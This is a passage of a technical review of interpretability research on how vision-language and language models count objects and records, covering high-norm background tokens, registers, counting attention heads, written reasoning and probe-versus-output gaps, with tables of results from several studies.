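CountScope results suggest that the lines helped by making the count restart at each one, much as it restarted in text when a different kind of fruit interrupted the list. In the last three rows, the tokens gave the row's own count an average probability of 0.37 with lines and 0.18 without them. The first row showed little difference, as expected if the count restarts, because the running count there equals the row's own count with or without lines.

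If the count restarts on each row, the model has to add the row counts to get the total. Rows of 4, 3, 5 and 4 objects total 16, but the largest running count is only 5. Hasani and colleagues had found that the model tends to answer with the largest running count when they swap objects between images. That rule can't produce the correct answers here, so the model must be able to combine several counts. The experiment doesn't show where it does this. The researchers also didn't report a control in which the lines leave all the objects in one group, so some of the improvement may come from the lines serving as visual landmarks.

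### Why background tokens make useful storage

A plain white cell looks like its neighbours, so a model can overwrite that cell's token and lose very little information. Darcet et al. (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that large vision transformers do this. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the output image tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They usually lay in cells that closely resembled their four neighbours.

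Probes showed that these high-norm tokens held less local information and more global information than ordinary tokens. A linear probe identified an ordinary token's place in the grid 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were better for predicting the class of the whole image. On a benchmark of aircraft types, a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for a single ordinary token and 87.3% for the CLS token. The gap between high-norm and ordinary tokens was much smaller on the more general ImageNet benchmark, where they gave 69.0% and 65.8% accuracy.

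Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model uses redundant tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. As a remedy, they added registers, which are extra learned tokens that have no image content and that the model discards after the last layer. In models trained with registers, the high-norm image tokens disappeared.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the class probes on more models. They treated the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model as high-norm:

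| Model | CLS token or average of all tokens | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 82.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The original finding holds in the first three models, two of which are fairly small, so it doesn't depend on size alone. The smallest DINOv2 has no real outliers and shows almost no difference. Among the hierarchical models, the advantage is small in Swin, which limits attention to windows, and reversed in PVT, which reduces the grid in stages. So not every vision transformer holds more global information in its high-norm tokens.

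Most of this research measures the class of an image, not the number of objects in it. A token can contain enough information to identify an aircraft without indicating how many aircraft there are. The studies make it plausible that a count could be stored in background tokens, but they don't show that it is.

### How much a model depends on these tokens

Removing tokens tests whether a model depends on them. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, removed about 90% of the image tokens partway through the encoder and checked whether the predicted class stayed the same. They kept randomly placed square regions and always retained any CLS token and registers. One of their models, SigLIP 2, has neither, and it forms high-norm tokens in the background. Removing tokens before the block numbered 6 gave these results:

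| Model | Tokens kept in addition to the random regions | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | None | 8.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | Five random image tokens | 11.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | Five image tokens with the highest norms | 36.6% |
| DINOv3 | CLS token and registers | 49.4% |
| DINOv3 | None | 3.9% |

Five of 441 image tokens therefore strongly affected SigLIP 2's predictions, and the random control shows that five extra tokens chosen at random would not have had the same effect. But the high-norm tokens may be necessary for a reason other than the information they store. Many later attention heads put much of their weight on these tokens, and removing them spreads that weight over the remaining ones.

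*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* reports that in the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the register with the longest vector was nearly identical from image to image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But a few very large coordinates dominated that comparison. Layer normalisation shrinks them before attention, so the other coordinates can still carry information about each image. A nearly constant token could also help a model count without storing anything, by acting as a reference token, as BOS does in text.

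Such tokens also appear to be redundant. In CLIP ViT-L/14, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found two or three high-norm tokens per image. When the researchers masked the most prominent one, another token developed a high norm and replaced it. Replacements appeared in a rough order. If the model stored a count in one of these background tokens, removing that token might change nothing, because the model could store the count in another.

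### Whether the language model reads them

High-norm tokens in the encoder can affect a VLM's answer only if the language model uses them. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) typically found three to five such tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5 7B. While the model answered, each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

The researchers then gave the language model only the high-norm tokens or only the others. The high-norm tokens alone worked well for questions about the general content of simple images, but the model answered questions about details in complex images better without them. Counting resembles both kinds of question, since the answer concerns the whole image but depends on every object. Luo and colleagues expect a handful of tokens to be too few to summarise a complex scene, which would make the high-norm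 tokens less useful for large counts.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports, in contrast, that the language model gives little attention to the encoder's high-norm tokens, and that the image tokens that receive heavy attention arise from the language model's own processing. Attention weights don't measure what a token contributes, so Luo and colleagues' test with separate groups of tokens is the stronger evidence that the language model can use the encoder's high-norm tokens, at least in LLaVA.

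### How registers separate local from global features

Registers change where global information can be stored. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* restricted the last attention layer of DINOv2 so that the CLS token could attend only to the image tokens or only to the registers. In the two smaller models, the output from the image tokens alone closely matched the normal output. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the registers alone gave the closer match. For one example image, the image tokens' contribution was almost unrelated to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009. A clean attention map over the objects may therefore show little about where the global result came from.

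The registers' content also differs from that of the high-norm tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates register features more with high-level concepts, and high-norm image tokens more with structure and texture. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) tested how well probes predict an image's overall appearance from the average of its image tokens. Adding the registers raised the $R^2$ for average brightness and colour from 0.735 to 0.820, but the $R^2$ for a small thumbnail of the image only from 0.211 to 0.228.

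A VLM that passes only image tokens to its language model would lose any total that the encoder had stored in registers or the CLS token. The language model would then have to count again from the object tokens.

Global information probably enters image tokens partly because all tokens share the same weights. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, gave the CLS token its own normalisation layers. The image tokens then became better at labelling the regions of an image, a local task, and the average score rose from 64.5 to 65.6. Classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. The gain in labelling is small, but it suggests that image tokens lose some local content when every token uses the same weights.

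### Suppressing the background

If the answer depends on a total stored in background tokens, reducing attention to the background should make counting worse. An experiment in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) can test this. The images showed up to 50 objects on textured backgrounds, and a segmentation model marked the image tokens that were at least 10% covered by objects. The researchers doubled the attention weights on these tokens in one group of decoder layers at a time, with or without halving the weights on the other image tokens, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one.

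The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with layers numbered from 0, were as follows. The error is the difference between the answer and the true count, divided by the true count, so lower is better:

| Layers changed | Accuracy, objects doubled | Error, objects doubled | Accuracy, background also halved | Error, background also halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 35% | 0.08 | 36% | 0.08 |
| 8–23 | 11% | 0.27 | 10% | 0.30 |
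| 24–31 | 33% | 0.08 | 35% | 0.07 |

The unmodified model had 33% accuracy and an error of 0.08. (The supplement's text reports some accuracies as errors, which makes the better methods look worse.) Changing the middle layers greatly reduced performance, but nearly all of the decline came from doubling the weights on the objects. Halving the background weights made little difference in any group of layers. Similarly, accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL 7B differed by at most one percentage point with and without suppression.

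These results are evidence against a model that reads the total only from the background, but the intervention was mild. Suppose a head puts 20% of its attention on object tokens, 40% on the background and 40% on text. Doubling the weight on objects and renormalizing gives each group a third. If the weight on the background is also halved, the background still gets 20%, which may be enough if many background tokens carry the same count. The textured backgrounds may also have contained fewer of the redundant cells in which high-norm tokens tend to form.

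On real photographs, suppression in Qwen3-VL's middle layers had a larger effect and lowered accuracy from 22.4% to 12.0%. The percentages fit a sample of only about 50 photographs, in which case this drop would be five images. Suppression in the late layers raised accuracy from 20.4% to 26.0%. Sengupta and colleagues also tested Kimi-VL, but its results with and without suppression are identical in every range of counts, which makes it doubtful that the suppression took effect in that model.

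A stricter test would block attention from the text to equal numbers of object tokens, ordinary background tokens and high-norm background tokens, one group at a time, and compare how much the answer changes.

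## Attention heads that gather the count for the answer

A vision-language model predicts the first word of its answer at the last token of the prompt. If the image tokens hold the count, attention has to move it to that last token. Patching groups of tokens layer by layer shows in which layers this happens, and patching single attention heads shows which heads contribute most.

### From the image to the last prompt token

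*Counting Circuits* traces how the count moves through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers with 28 heads each. The researchers made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of black dots in otherwise matching layouts, for example five dots in the source image and three in the target. They asked the model for only a number, so the first token it generated was its answer. At each layer, they copied one group of tokens from the source run into the target run and recorded how often the answer changed to the source count.

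Copying the image tokens had a strong, steady effect before layer 15. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. Copying the question made almost no difference at any layer, so the count seems to move from the image tokens to the last prompt token without passing through the question.

The last prompt token holds the count before the model can express it as a word. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a token's vector at earlier layers. For this token, the correct number began to appear among the ten most likely words between layers 19 and 26, and it ranked first only at layers 27 and 28. The last few layers may therefore mostly convert a count the token already holds into a word.

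The researchers also averaged the vectors of the object tokens and trained a small network to predict the count from the average. Its accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23, just as the image tokens were losing their effect on the answer. An average does not reveal how many vectors went into it, so the vectors themselves must have changed with the count. In Huang and Chang's vision transformer, a probe could likewise decode the count from object tokens in layers where patching them no longer affected the output.

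InternVL3.5 8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same shift in effect from the image tokens to the last prompt token. LLaVA-1.5 7B counted only 24% of the dot images correctly, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL. Its image tokens also lost their effect, but the last prompt token never gained one. The researchers suggest that LLaVA moves the count directly into the tokens it generates. This could happen if, for example, the model first generated a space and then predicted the number from that token.

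In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four vision-language models they had fine-tuned to count coloured shapes. They copied all the image tokens between 5,184 pairs of images with one to nine objects. Copying almost always changed the answer in the early and middle layers and had no effect in the last layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the transition came at about layers 18 to 22.

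The transition also varied with how the models were trained to answer. When Alghisi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the number directly, the transition was more gradual and depended on the count, which they take as a sign that larger counts need more layers. When they trained it to write each object's coordinates before the number, the transition came at about the same layer for every count. They suggest this training gives the model a more stable internal representation of the count. A simpler explanation is that a model writing coordinates only has to locate one object at a time, which takes the same number of layers however many objects there are.

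### What the most important heads contribute

To find the heads that carry the count, *Counting Circuits* repeated the patching on dot images but copied the output of only one head at a time. A head's score is the change this causes in the logit difference between the two answers. Of the 784 heads, 43 (5.5%) scored above the chosen threshold of 0.05.

The score doesn't reveal what a head contributes, so the researchers developed HeadLens, which translates a head's output into words. A transformer layer joins the outputs of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the result is a sum with one term per head. HeadLens decodes a single term:

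$$\tilde h_i=[0,\dots,0,\;h_i,\;0,\dots,0],\qquad p_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,T(\tilde h_i W_O)+c\big)$$

The steps are as follows:

1. $\tilde h_i$ contains the output $h_i$ of head $i$, with zeros in place of the other heads' outputs.
2. Multiplying by $W_O$ gives the vector that this head adds to the residual stream.
3. The translator $T(z)=Az+b$ converts this vector from the layer's own directions to those that the last layer uses.
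4. The model's output layer, with weights $U$ and offset $c$, turns the result into a probability $p_i$ for every word.

For one image of three dots, head 23 in layer 19 and head 26 in layer 26 both decoded to the Chinese character for three.

For HeadLens, the researchers trained one translator per layer on the combined output of all the layer's heads, so that the decoded words matched the model's final answer. An older method, AttentionLens, trains a separate translator for every head. Its top word matched the model's answer for 41% of images on average across all heads, compared with 16% for HeadLens. Since few heads had a measurable effect on the answer, the higher figure suggests that the separate translators had learned to predict the answer themselves.

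HeadLens has a related weakness. Its translator turns even a zero vector into the offset $b$, and the researchers trained it on images for which the answer was always a number. A head that contributes nothing could therefore still decode to a number. It is more informative to check whether the decoded number changes with the image, as the last two columns of this table do:

| Head | Score | Attention on image tokens | Correct number in top ten words | Correct number ranked first |
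|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.80 | 3% | 83% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 24 | 0.79 | 30% | 83% | 53% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.72 | 31% | 92% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.52 | 94% | 13% | 3% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.39 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Layer 22, head 13 | 0.29 | 54% | 68% | 48% |

The researchers divide the counting heads into two main groups. *Routing heads* lie mostly in the middle layers, attend strongly to the image and bring information from it into the text. *Aggregation heads* lie in later layers, attend mostly to text and collect count information that earlier heads have moved there. The three heads in layer 26 are the clearest examples of aggregation.

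The division between the two types of head is not sharp. According to the main text, routing heads decode to numbers, but according to the appendix, they do not directly encode any. For two of the strongest, in layers 16 and 18, the correct number was among the top ten words for only 10–13% of images. A head that always decoded to "four" would reach 10%, because the images covered ten counts equally often. These heads may move information that later layers still have to turn into a number. Head 13 in layer 22 attends mostly to the image and also decodes to the right number, so it fits the descriptions of both types.

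Even the routing heads give most of their attention to the background. Head 10 in layer 18 puts 94% of its attention on the image, but only 13% of that falls on regions with objects. The images have 144 cells and an average of 5.5 dots, each inside one cell, so uniform attention would give the dots about 4%. The head gives the dots roughly three times that share, but it could still get a count from background tokens. Attention weights alone can't show whether it does.

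The paper also describes a head in layer 26 that decodes to "1" whenever an object is present, which it interprets as an existence detector. Every image in its dot dataset had at least one dot, so a head that always decoded to "1" would have looked the same.

### Reading all the records at once

In text, the items to count may be scattered over thousands of words. Shan and colleagues, for example, hid records of city scores in long essays. In passages of 1,000 tokens, models that answered directly had a median accuracy of 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. These medians are across 12 comparison groups, most of which consist of a single model that can answer with or without written reasoning.

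To find the heads that collect the records, the researchers measured attention from the last token before the answer. For each head, they calculated a broad retrieval score:

$$B=\frac{M\,e^{H}}{N},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\ln p_j$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $M$ is the head's total attention on them, and $p_j$ is the share of $M$ that record $j$ receives. The term $e^H$ is the effective number of records the head attends to. It equals $N$ if the attention is even and 1 if a single record gets all of it. For a head that puts 60% of its attention on four records, the score depends on how it divides that attention:

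| Attention on the four records | Effective number of records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.60, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

Shan and colleagues selected the 32 heads with the highest average scores among the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, and the top six in Gemma 4 E4B. In both groups, the effective number of records averaged about 80% of the true number.

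A high score shows that a head reads from many records, but not how it gets their number. Attention returns an average, so the number could come from running counts stored at the records or from a comparison with a reference token.

### Form, retrieve and consolidate

Shan and colleagues divided the direct answer into three stages and tested each with an intervention. In the first, *form*, the tokens of each record come to represent a running count. They replaced all the records with ordinary text of the same length, then copied the original vectors back at those positions, one layer at a time. At layer 1, this reduced the counting error by an amount equal to roughly half the true count. The two inputs differ only at these positions, so a large effect in the first layers was certain. The depth at which the effect faded is more informative. It fell below 5% after layer 23 of 36 in Qwen and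 after layer 18 of 42 in Gemma.

In the second stage, *retrieve*, heads at the answer position collect information from the records. When the researchers silenced the selected heads at that position, Qwen's answer changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count, or about two records in a passage with four. Silencing the same number of random heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0%. In Gemma, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%. The researchers had selected the heads by where they attend, so the large difference is good evidence that this attention pattern identifies heads the answer depends on.

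The layers identified for these two stages don't fully match. The high-scoring heads are mainly in layers 22 to 29 in Qwen and 30 to 36 in Gemma, where copying the record tokens had little or no effect. Gemma's last layers reuse keys and values from layers 23 and 24, which explains part of the gap. Silencing a head also removes whatever it reads from tokens outside the records, and some of the information about the records may already have moved to those tokens by these layers.

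In the last stage, *consolidate*, the answer position holds the total. Copying its final-layer vector from one prompt to another changed the answer to the source prompt's count in 23 of 24 pairs for Qwen and all 26 for Gemma, but this was almost guaranteed because the model predicts the answer from that vector. Stronger evidence comes from removing three directions along which the answer position's vectors vary with the count, at layer 30 in Qwen and layer 38 in Gemma. This raised the error by over 50 percentage points more than removing an equally large component in other directions did. A similar removal from the outputs of a few retrieval heads raised the error by 12.6 points in Qwen and 9.8 in Gemma, so the part of the count that these heads supply along those directions is fairly small.

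Measurements at the answer position favour the explanation that the direct answer fails for larger counts because the average vectors for neighbouring counts move closer together. Shan and colleagues, who made the measurements, suggest instead that a broad read accumulates noise as the number of records grows. From near one record to near ten, the distance between neighbouring counts shrank to 6% of its initial size in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The noise changed much less, falling to 0.65 times its initial size in Qwen and rising to 1.25 times in Gemma. Relative to the distance, the noise was about eight times larger near ten records than near one. For comparison, if a head weighs the records equally against one reference token, the steps between counts shrink to about 8% over the same range. Other mechanisms could produce similar compression, so the agreement doesn't prove that the models count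 this way.

### Reading one record at a time

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can replace the single broad read with many narrow ones. It finds a record, writes it down and then looks for the next. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across Shan and colleagues' 12 groups, averaged over passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

Just before the model writes a record, certain heads attend mainly to that record in the passage. In one example from Qwen, 89–92% of the attention a head gave to records went to the next one. Silencing the heads with the most targeted attention (128 in Qwen and six in Gemma) raised the failure rate for finding the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Silencing random heads raised it by 10 points in Qwen and 7 in Gemma.

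The running count also becomes easier to decode. Assigning each vector to the nearest average gave the correct running count 98% of the time in the written list, compared with 46% at the records in the passage when Qwen answered directly. However, the 98% comes from 30 passages where Qwen wrote complete, correct, consecutively numbered lists, so the vectors may partly reflect the visible numbering. On the full set of passages, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 46% to 59%, and Gemma's from 40% to 72%. In Qwen, the benefit is clearer at the answer position, where the total could be decoded 99% of the time with reasoning and 67% without.

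In the copying experiment with unnumbered lists, copying one listed record's vectors onto the record before it usually made the model skip a record. The model then continued from its new place without further copying, and the next record was correct in 44 of the 45 successful trials. Copying in the other direction made Qwen repeat a record in 29 of 30 trials, but it continued correctly from there in only five. The researchers suggest that repeating a record may prompt Qwen to recheck or restart its list.

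Once the model has listed the records one after another in its written reasoning, it takes the answer from that text and hardly needs the original passage. Setting the vectors of the original records to zero left accuracy unchanged at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while setting the vectors of the written reasoning to zero lowered it to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma.

Coordinates play the same role in images. Alghisi and colleagues trained their models to write coordinates, then replaced the image with a black square and supplied the correct coordinates as text. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. When they instead deleted one coordinate, accuracy fell by more than 81 points, because the models did not recover the missing object from the image.

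The coordinates also have to identify the objects. In another training version, the researchers replaced every coordinate with the letter X, so the model wrote an identical mark for each object and the list didn't show which objects it had already counted. The model still counted up to nine objects, the training range, with at least 97% accuracy, but on images with 10 to 18 objects accuracy fell by 60 to 91 points.

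Counting through a list fails in a different way from a broad read. If the model misses each record with probability $\gamma$, and the misses are independent, the chance of a correct total is

$$(1-\gamma)^N\approx 1-N\gamma \quad\text{when } N\gamma \text{ is small}$$

If the model fails on 1% of records, it counts correctly in 82% of passages with 20 records, and a 5% failure rate lowers that to 36%. Gemma 4 E4B with reasoning counted five records correctly every time in 1,000-token passages, but only 43% of the time in 20,000-token passages. The formula gives a failure rate of about 15% per record for the longer passages.

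Shan and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to the final answers and didn't measure how often the models missed a record. The fitted rate therefore includes the effects of other problems, such as reasoning that runs into the length limit. The formula also assumes that errors never cancel, although a model that misses one record and lists another twice still gets the right total. Even so, the formula with a separate $\gamma$ for each passage length predicted median accuracy well at counts the researchers had left out of the fit ($R^2=0.92$).

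To test whether these two ways of reading require a large pretrained model, the researchers trained two four-layer transformers from scratch to count certain letters in 256 characters of shuffled Shakespeare. The models differed only in whether they listed the letters before answering. The model that listed them reached 95% accuracy and developed targeted heads in its last layer, while the one that answered directly levelled off at 21% and developed broad heads in its first layer. Each model was trained only once, but the contrast suggests that the format of the training examples is enough to determine which way of reading a model learns.

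### Dividing a list into parts

A model can also read in groups instead of single items. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, divided long lists with vertical bars and asked models to write down the count of each part before the total. They compared this with undivided lists and with prompts that asked only for the total:

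| List | Requested output | Qwen2.5 7B, 11–20 items | Qwen2.5 7B, 41–50 items | GPT-4o, 91–100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | Total only | 38% | 0% | 24% |
| Undivided | Count step by step | 45% | 0% | 26% |
| Divided | Total only | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| Divided | Count of each part, then total | 95% | 24% | 86% |

Neither change helped much alone. Dividing the list without writing the partial counts made both models worse on most lists, probably because the count restarts at each bar and the model has to add several numbers in a single pass. Dividing images with lines affected the running count similarly.

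Interventions on Qwen2.5 7B support the same account. When the model writes the count for one part of the list, that number attends most strongly to the part's last item and last comma, mainly in layers 19 to 23. When Hasani and colleagues set these two tokens to zero, the probability of the correct partial count fell sharply. The final answer attends mostly to the partial counts the model has written, and only weakly to the list. When they blocked one head at a time, head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for the partial counts, and head 1 in the same layer mattered most for the total.

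The researchers also swapped partial counts between two lists. One response contained the counts 7, 4 and 8 (total 19), and the other contained 5, 6 and 3 (total 14). They swapped the activations at the second count in layers 18 to 24, so that 4 and 6 changed places internally while the text stayed the same. The totals became 21 and 12, as expected. Across many such swaps, swapping reliably removed the original total, but the average log probability of the new total was only −2.9, or a probability of about 5%.

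Partial counts let a model count longer lists, but its accuracy still falls as the lists grow. Lists of 11 to 20 items had about two parts, so Qwen's 95% accuracy implies that it handled about 97.5% of parts correctly. At that rate, it should have scored about 86% on lists of 41 to 50 items, which had about six parts, but it scored 24%. Longer lists must also cause other errors, for example in finding the right part or adding more numbers.

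### Comparing two totals

Other questions also depend on a sum over many tokens. In *Counting on Thinking*, models saw letters one at a time, each in a separate turn of a conversation, and then had to say which of two target letters had appeared more often. If the targets are A and B, the correct method adds 1 for every A, subtracts 1 for every B and ignores other letters:

$$z_i=z_{i-1}+x_i,\qquad x_i\in\{+1,-1,0\}$$

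The answer is A if the final sum is positive and B if it is negative. Every letter should have the same influence regardless of position. The researchers measured the actual influence by fitting a regression that predicts the model's final preference for A over B from the letter at each position.

When seven models answered directly, they performed close to guessing in most conditions. The last letters had far more influence on the answer than the rest, and those in the middle had very little. If each A counts as +1 and each B as −1, the correct sum for the sequence A, A, A, B, B is +1. If the last two letters count five times as much as the others, the sum is −7 and the model wrongly answers B.

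Softmax attention could in principle solve this task without a reference token, because an average preserves which of two counts is larger. The models' failure is therefore more likely to come from what they learned than from the architecture. Feedback within a conversation didn't correct it. Over ten games, the models became more confident but less accurate, and recent letters influenced them more.

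With written reasoning, all positions had nearly equal influence, yet in the four models whose attention the researchers recorded, the final answer still attended mainly to the first and last letters. The sum had already formed during the reasoning. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models went through the letters again, wrote down intermediate counts and attended to those counts when answering. The reasoning grew longer with the number of letters, which is consistent with recounting.

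The researchers conclude that the model constructs a total when it reasons but not when it answers directly. They acknowledge that the attention patterns don't rule out a running total that already exists at the latest letter but goes unused in the direct answer. Patching that letter's vector between sequences with different totals would test this more directly.

### How localised the heads are

A few heads have much larger effects than the rest. In *Counting Circuits*, the three strongest, all in layer 26, account for 44% of the summed scores of the top 20. The total of 43 important heads is less meaningful, because the twentieth-ranked head scores only 0.054. If the ranking and the total use the same scores, the other 23 heads must score between 0.050 and 0.054, and raising the threshold to 0.06 would leave 19.

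A low score doesn't show that a head does nothing, since backup heads can hide its contribution. Shan and colleagues found that models differ in this respect when they reason in writing. In Gemma, silencing a single head in layer 30 reduced success at finding the next record to one in ten. Qwen still found at least nine in ten after the researchers silenced its 64 most targeted heads, and success fell to four in ten only when they silenced 128. When they silenced smaller groups, some of the remaining heads in later layers attended more strongly to the next record. These heads may have compensated for the loss, but the researchers did not test this.

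The controls show that other heads matter too. Silencing randomly chosen heads, none of them from the selected set, for the rest of the response still made the final count wrong in 37% of cases for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. These heads may support general abilities such as keeping to the list format.

The most important heads also serve tasks other than counting. *Counting Circuits* ranked the heads of Qwen2.5-VL for several visual tasks and found that counting shared more than a third of its top 20 heads with tasks that require reasoning, whereas two random sets of 20 from the model's 784 heads would share half a head on average. The overlap with naming colours was small. Fine-tuning on synthetic counting images, partly aimed at the identified heads, raised the model's average score on three general benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points, while similar training on colours and shapes lowered it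 by 0.3 points.

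## When the count is present but the answer is wrong

A model can give a wrong count because it never computed the right one, or because it computed the right one but output a different number. Three studies from 2026 argue for the second explanation because probes could decode the correct count from models that answered incorrectly. But a decodable count need not affect the answer, as with the late object tokens in Huang and Chang's vision transformer. The interventions in these studies are therefore stronger evidence than the probe scores.

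### Counts that barely affect the output layer

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, gave language models short passages that mentioned cats and other animals, and asked for the number of cats. The main results come from Qwen3-8B. When Garcia allowed only the digits 1 to 9 as answers, the model was right 13.7% of the time, little better than guessing (11%). But a ridge regression probe on the vector at the last prompt token predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.993 at layer 2, and rounding its prediction gave the correct count for 96% of test prompts. Models from the Pythia, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, also had accurate probes but poor answers.

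Garcia's explanation is geometric. The output layer has a row of weights $w_k$ for each word $k$, and the word's logit is the dot product of $w_k$ with the final vector. If the final vector moves a distance $s$ along the direction that encodes the count, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \ell_k = s\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between that direction and $w_k$. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for numbers averaged 0.016 in absolute value and stayed at or below 0.032 in every layer. Random directions gave 0.013. On this account, a change in the encoded count hardly changes the logits of the digits.

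Garcia tried two repairs. The first retrained only the nine output rows for the digits. The second applied LoRA, which trains a small correction to chosen weight matrices, to the query and value matrices of every attention layer.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Only digits allowed | Any next word allowed | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
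| Attention weights (LoRA) | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The 60.3% comes from a version of the nine rows that Garcia trained to outscore other words as well. The 83.1% is the average of five runs trained on a mixture of counting animals, counting letters and addition. Three runs trained only on counting animals reached 94.5–97.0%.

The 0% accuracy in free generation is mostly due to output format. In a check with an eight-token limit, the model with retrained rows wrote words but never a digit. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, the model's accuracy was 59.2%.

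These results don't show that the poor alignment causes the errors. On more varied, natural-sounding prompts, Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of questions correctly when it could write up to 15 tokens, yet the average cosine was 0.015, as low as before. The measured alignment also depends on the direction chosen, because a probe's weights need not point along the direction in which the vectors change as the count grows. The difference between average vectors measures that change more directly, and in the last layers its cosine with the digit rows was 0.038, about three times the random level.

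Retraining the nine rows is also a form of probing, because the rows act as a nine-class linear classifier on the final vector. Their success confirms that the count can be decoded from that vector, but not that the original model used it. Garcia also reports that a logistic regression on final-layer vectors reached 100%. Both classifiers are linear, so if they had used the same prompts, the nine rows' limit of about 60% would have to come from their training.

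The LoRA result has a different weakness, because training on counting examples can teach a model to count better. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that the model had already computed the correct count before training, or that the fault is in attention. In a single-run comparison, LoRA on the feed-forward layers alone reached 96.0% in free generation, while LoRA on the query and value matrices reached 63.5%.

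### A late layer that changes the answer

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five language models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. The other three gave a fixed wrong answer:

| Model | Answer | Layer whose MLP sets it | Depth | Probe $R^2$ there |
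|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 8 | 14 | 87.5% | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14 | 22, then 26 | 78.5%, 92.8% | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 24 | 85.7% | 0.977 |

To locate these answers, Venkatesh applied the logit lens at three points in each layer: before attention, after attention and after the MLP. In Llama-3.2 1B, the highest-ranked number was 12 before and after layer 14's attention, then 8 after that layer's MLP. In the 3B model, the MLP at layer 22 introduced 14, layer 24 changed it to 10, and the MLP at layer 26 restored 14. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count.

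The logit lens supports only part of that conclusion. For lists of 8 to 15 apples, the highest-ranked number entering layer 14 of the 1B model was always 12, so for ten apples the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. The highest-ranked number entering layer 26 of the 3B model was 10 for ten, eleven and twelve apples, so it was right for ten only by coincidence. If the correct count was present at these points, the output layer could not yet decode it.

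Removing the MLPs gives a similarly mixed picture. In the 1B model, setting the output of the layer 14 MLP to zero left the answer at 8 for nine to eleven apples and changed it to 16 for twelve and fifteen. In the 3B model, Venkatesh either set the layer 26 output to zero or replaced it with its average over lists of ten different words:

| Apples in list | Answer with output set to zero | Answer with average output |
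|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 |

Both changes always moved the logits towards the correct answer, so this MLP contributes to the errors. But zeroing its output gave the right count for only one of the six lengths, and replacing it with the average gave the right count for three. Using the average may also have pushed answers towards 11, because the model answers 11 for a list of ten different words.

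Changing the format provides stronger evidence that the 3B model can find the right answer. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the ten apples, the model answered 10, and the layer 26 MLP favoured 10 over 14. In the 1B model, no separator helped, but lists of the digits 1 or 0 produced the correct answer. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the paper reports both that commas restore the correct answer and that no separator does. These successes show that the models can sometimes count ten items, but not that the same count was present and then lost in the prompts they got wrong.

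### Separate probes for true and stated counts

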